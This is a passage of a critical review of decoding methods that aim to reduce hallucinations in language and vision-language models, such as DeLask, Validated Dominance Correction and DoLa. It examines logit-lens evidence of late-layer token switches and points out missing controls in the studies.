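In one experiment that bears on the theory, the researchers skipped each decoder layer of Llama-3-8B in turn and compared the resulting accuracy with that layer's driftance. Skipping layers with strongly negative driftance tended to raise accuracy, except for the last layer. But the main tests include no control that halves the same number of randomly chosen late updates, so we can't tell whether driftance identifies harmful layers or whether weakening any late layers a little would work as well.

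The paper calls DeLask lightweight but gives no running times. Llama-3-8B's unembedding matrix has about 525 million entries, and DeLask has to apply it at about 18 additional layers. This adds more than 9 billion multiplications per token, more than the model normally performs in total.

### When "red" overtakes "black"

The last layers of a model that describes images can replace a correct candidate with a wrong one. In *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a black apple and decoded every layer with the logit lens. The top candidates in the early layers were mostly unrelated to the picture. Around layer 17, as the model's attention concentrated on the apple, "black" became the top candidate. It stayed there through the middle layers, but "red" overtook it in the last two layers and became the output.

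In the same output, "brick" also displaced "side" in the late layers, but "brick" was correct. Lyu and colleagues found such switches in both correct and hallucinated outputs, so they examined where the winning token came from. They decoded what the attention and the multilayer perceptron each added at every layer, and "red" never ranked first in either. They propose that a hallucinated token can win by accumulation, ranking second or third in many updates without ranking first in any of them.

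This is arithmetically possible because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose one update adds 3 points to "black", another adds 3 to "shiny", a third adds 3 to "round", and each also adds 2 to "red". "Red" leads none of the updates, but it ends with 6 points while the others have 3 each. Gradual accumulation is also compatible with an abrupt switch in the leading token at the end. However, the evidence is mainly lists of leading tokens from selected examples. The paper doesn't report the total number of points the updates gave "red" relative to "black", which would test the account directly.

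The paper's correction method, Validated Dominance Correction (VDC), accepts a generated token if it ranked first in the attention or perceptron output of at least one layer. Otherwise, VDC replaces it with the token that ranked first most often across the attention outputs, perceptron outputs and residual stream. In the apple example, VDC rejects "red" because it never ranked first in any layer's attention or perceptron output.

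In image captions of up to 128 tokens, VDC reduced the share that mentioned an object not in the picture from 55.1% to 33.6% in LLaVA-1.5, from 57.4% to 38.2% in InstructBLIP and from 52.1% to 34.2% in Qwen-VL. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. This may be because "yes" and "no" are each the top candidate in some output at some layer on most of these questions, which would leave VDC little to replace.

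The caption gains are large, but they are measured against random sampling, which sometimes picks unlikely tokens. Such a token will seldom have been the top candidate at any layer, so VDC may often just replace it with a more probable one. Greedy decoding would do the same without using the middle layers. The paper's main text doesn't compare VDC with greedy decoding, but one of its experiments with LLaVA-1.5 helps to estimate the effect by varying which outputs count when VDC checks a token.

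| Outputs in which a token may rank first to pass | Captions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.1% | 70.6% |
| Residual stream only | 47.1% | 64.2% |
| Attention and perceptron | 33.6% | 69.9% |
| All three | 44.2% | 68.4% |

The model's top token always ranks first in the residual stream at the final layer. If the check includes that layer, as the paper's formula does for the other outputs, the version in the last row can only replace tokens that greedy decoding would not have chosen. That version still cut hallucinated captions by 10.9 points, about half of the full method's 21.5. If so, at least that half of the reduction is not evidence that the method corrects errors like "red", which was the model's top choice.

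When VDC drew replacements only from the attention and perceptron outputs, the share of captions with hallucinations fell further, to 26.2%, but the captions mentioned only 44.6% of the real objects, compared with 69.9% for the standard version. A control that replaced the rejected tokens with randomly chosen plausible words would show whether the middle layers supply the right correction, but the main text doesn't include one.

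### What success would prove

The caption results show that a method's success may be weak evidence for the theory behind it. DoLa would increase the lead of "red" over "black", because "red" rose late. Yet in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, DoLa also had a lower rate of hallucinated captions than ordinary sampling, 47.8% compared with 55.1% in LLaVA-1.5. They took DoLa's figure from earlier papers, so the settings may differ. If the comparison holds, amplifying late changes and undoing them both reduce hallucinations on the same test, so at least one must work for a reason other than its stated theory.

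A change in confidence alone can raise a model's MC2 score. Suppose a model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8. Taking the square root of both and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.33 and 0.67. The model still prefers the wrong answer, but its MC2 score on that question has risen from 20% to 33%. Halving late updates could have a similar effect, and the layer-skipping paper doesn't compare DeLask with a simple adjustment of the final probabilities. MC1 depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so gains in MC1 are better evidence that answers changed.

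Word frequency may also explain some of the gain, especially for DoLa. Dividing by an early layer's probabilities penalises tokens that are probable at that layer. If some tokens are probable there regardless of the question, the contrast acts partly as a fixed penalty on them. Dividing instead by each token's average probability over a large body of text would show how much of the gain such a penalty can produce, but Chuang and colleagues don't report this test.

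A study would have to show which answers changed to connect a gain to drift. Researchers could collect one group of questions on which the right candidate led in the middle layers but lost the lead late, as "black" did, and another on which it took the lead only late. Weakening the late updates should repair many answers in the first group and spoil many in the second. Weakening randomly chosen updates by the same amount should have much less of either effect. Halawi and colleagues came closest to this when they tested attention heads in GPT-J with a random control, but they studied errors they had induced with false examples. The studies of DoLa, DeLask and VDC report overall scores, which can't show whether the repaired answers are the ones that had drifted.
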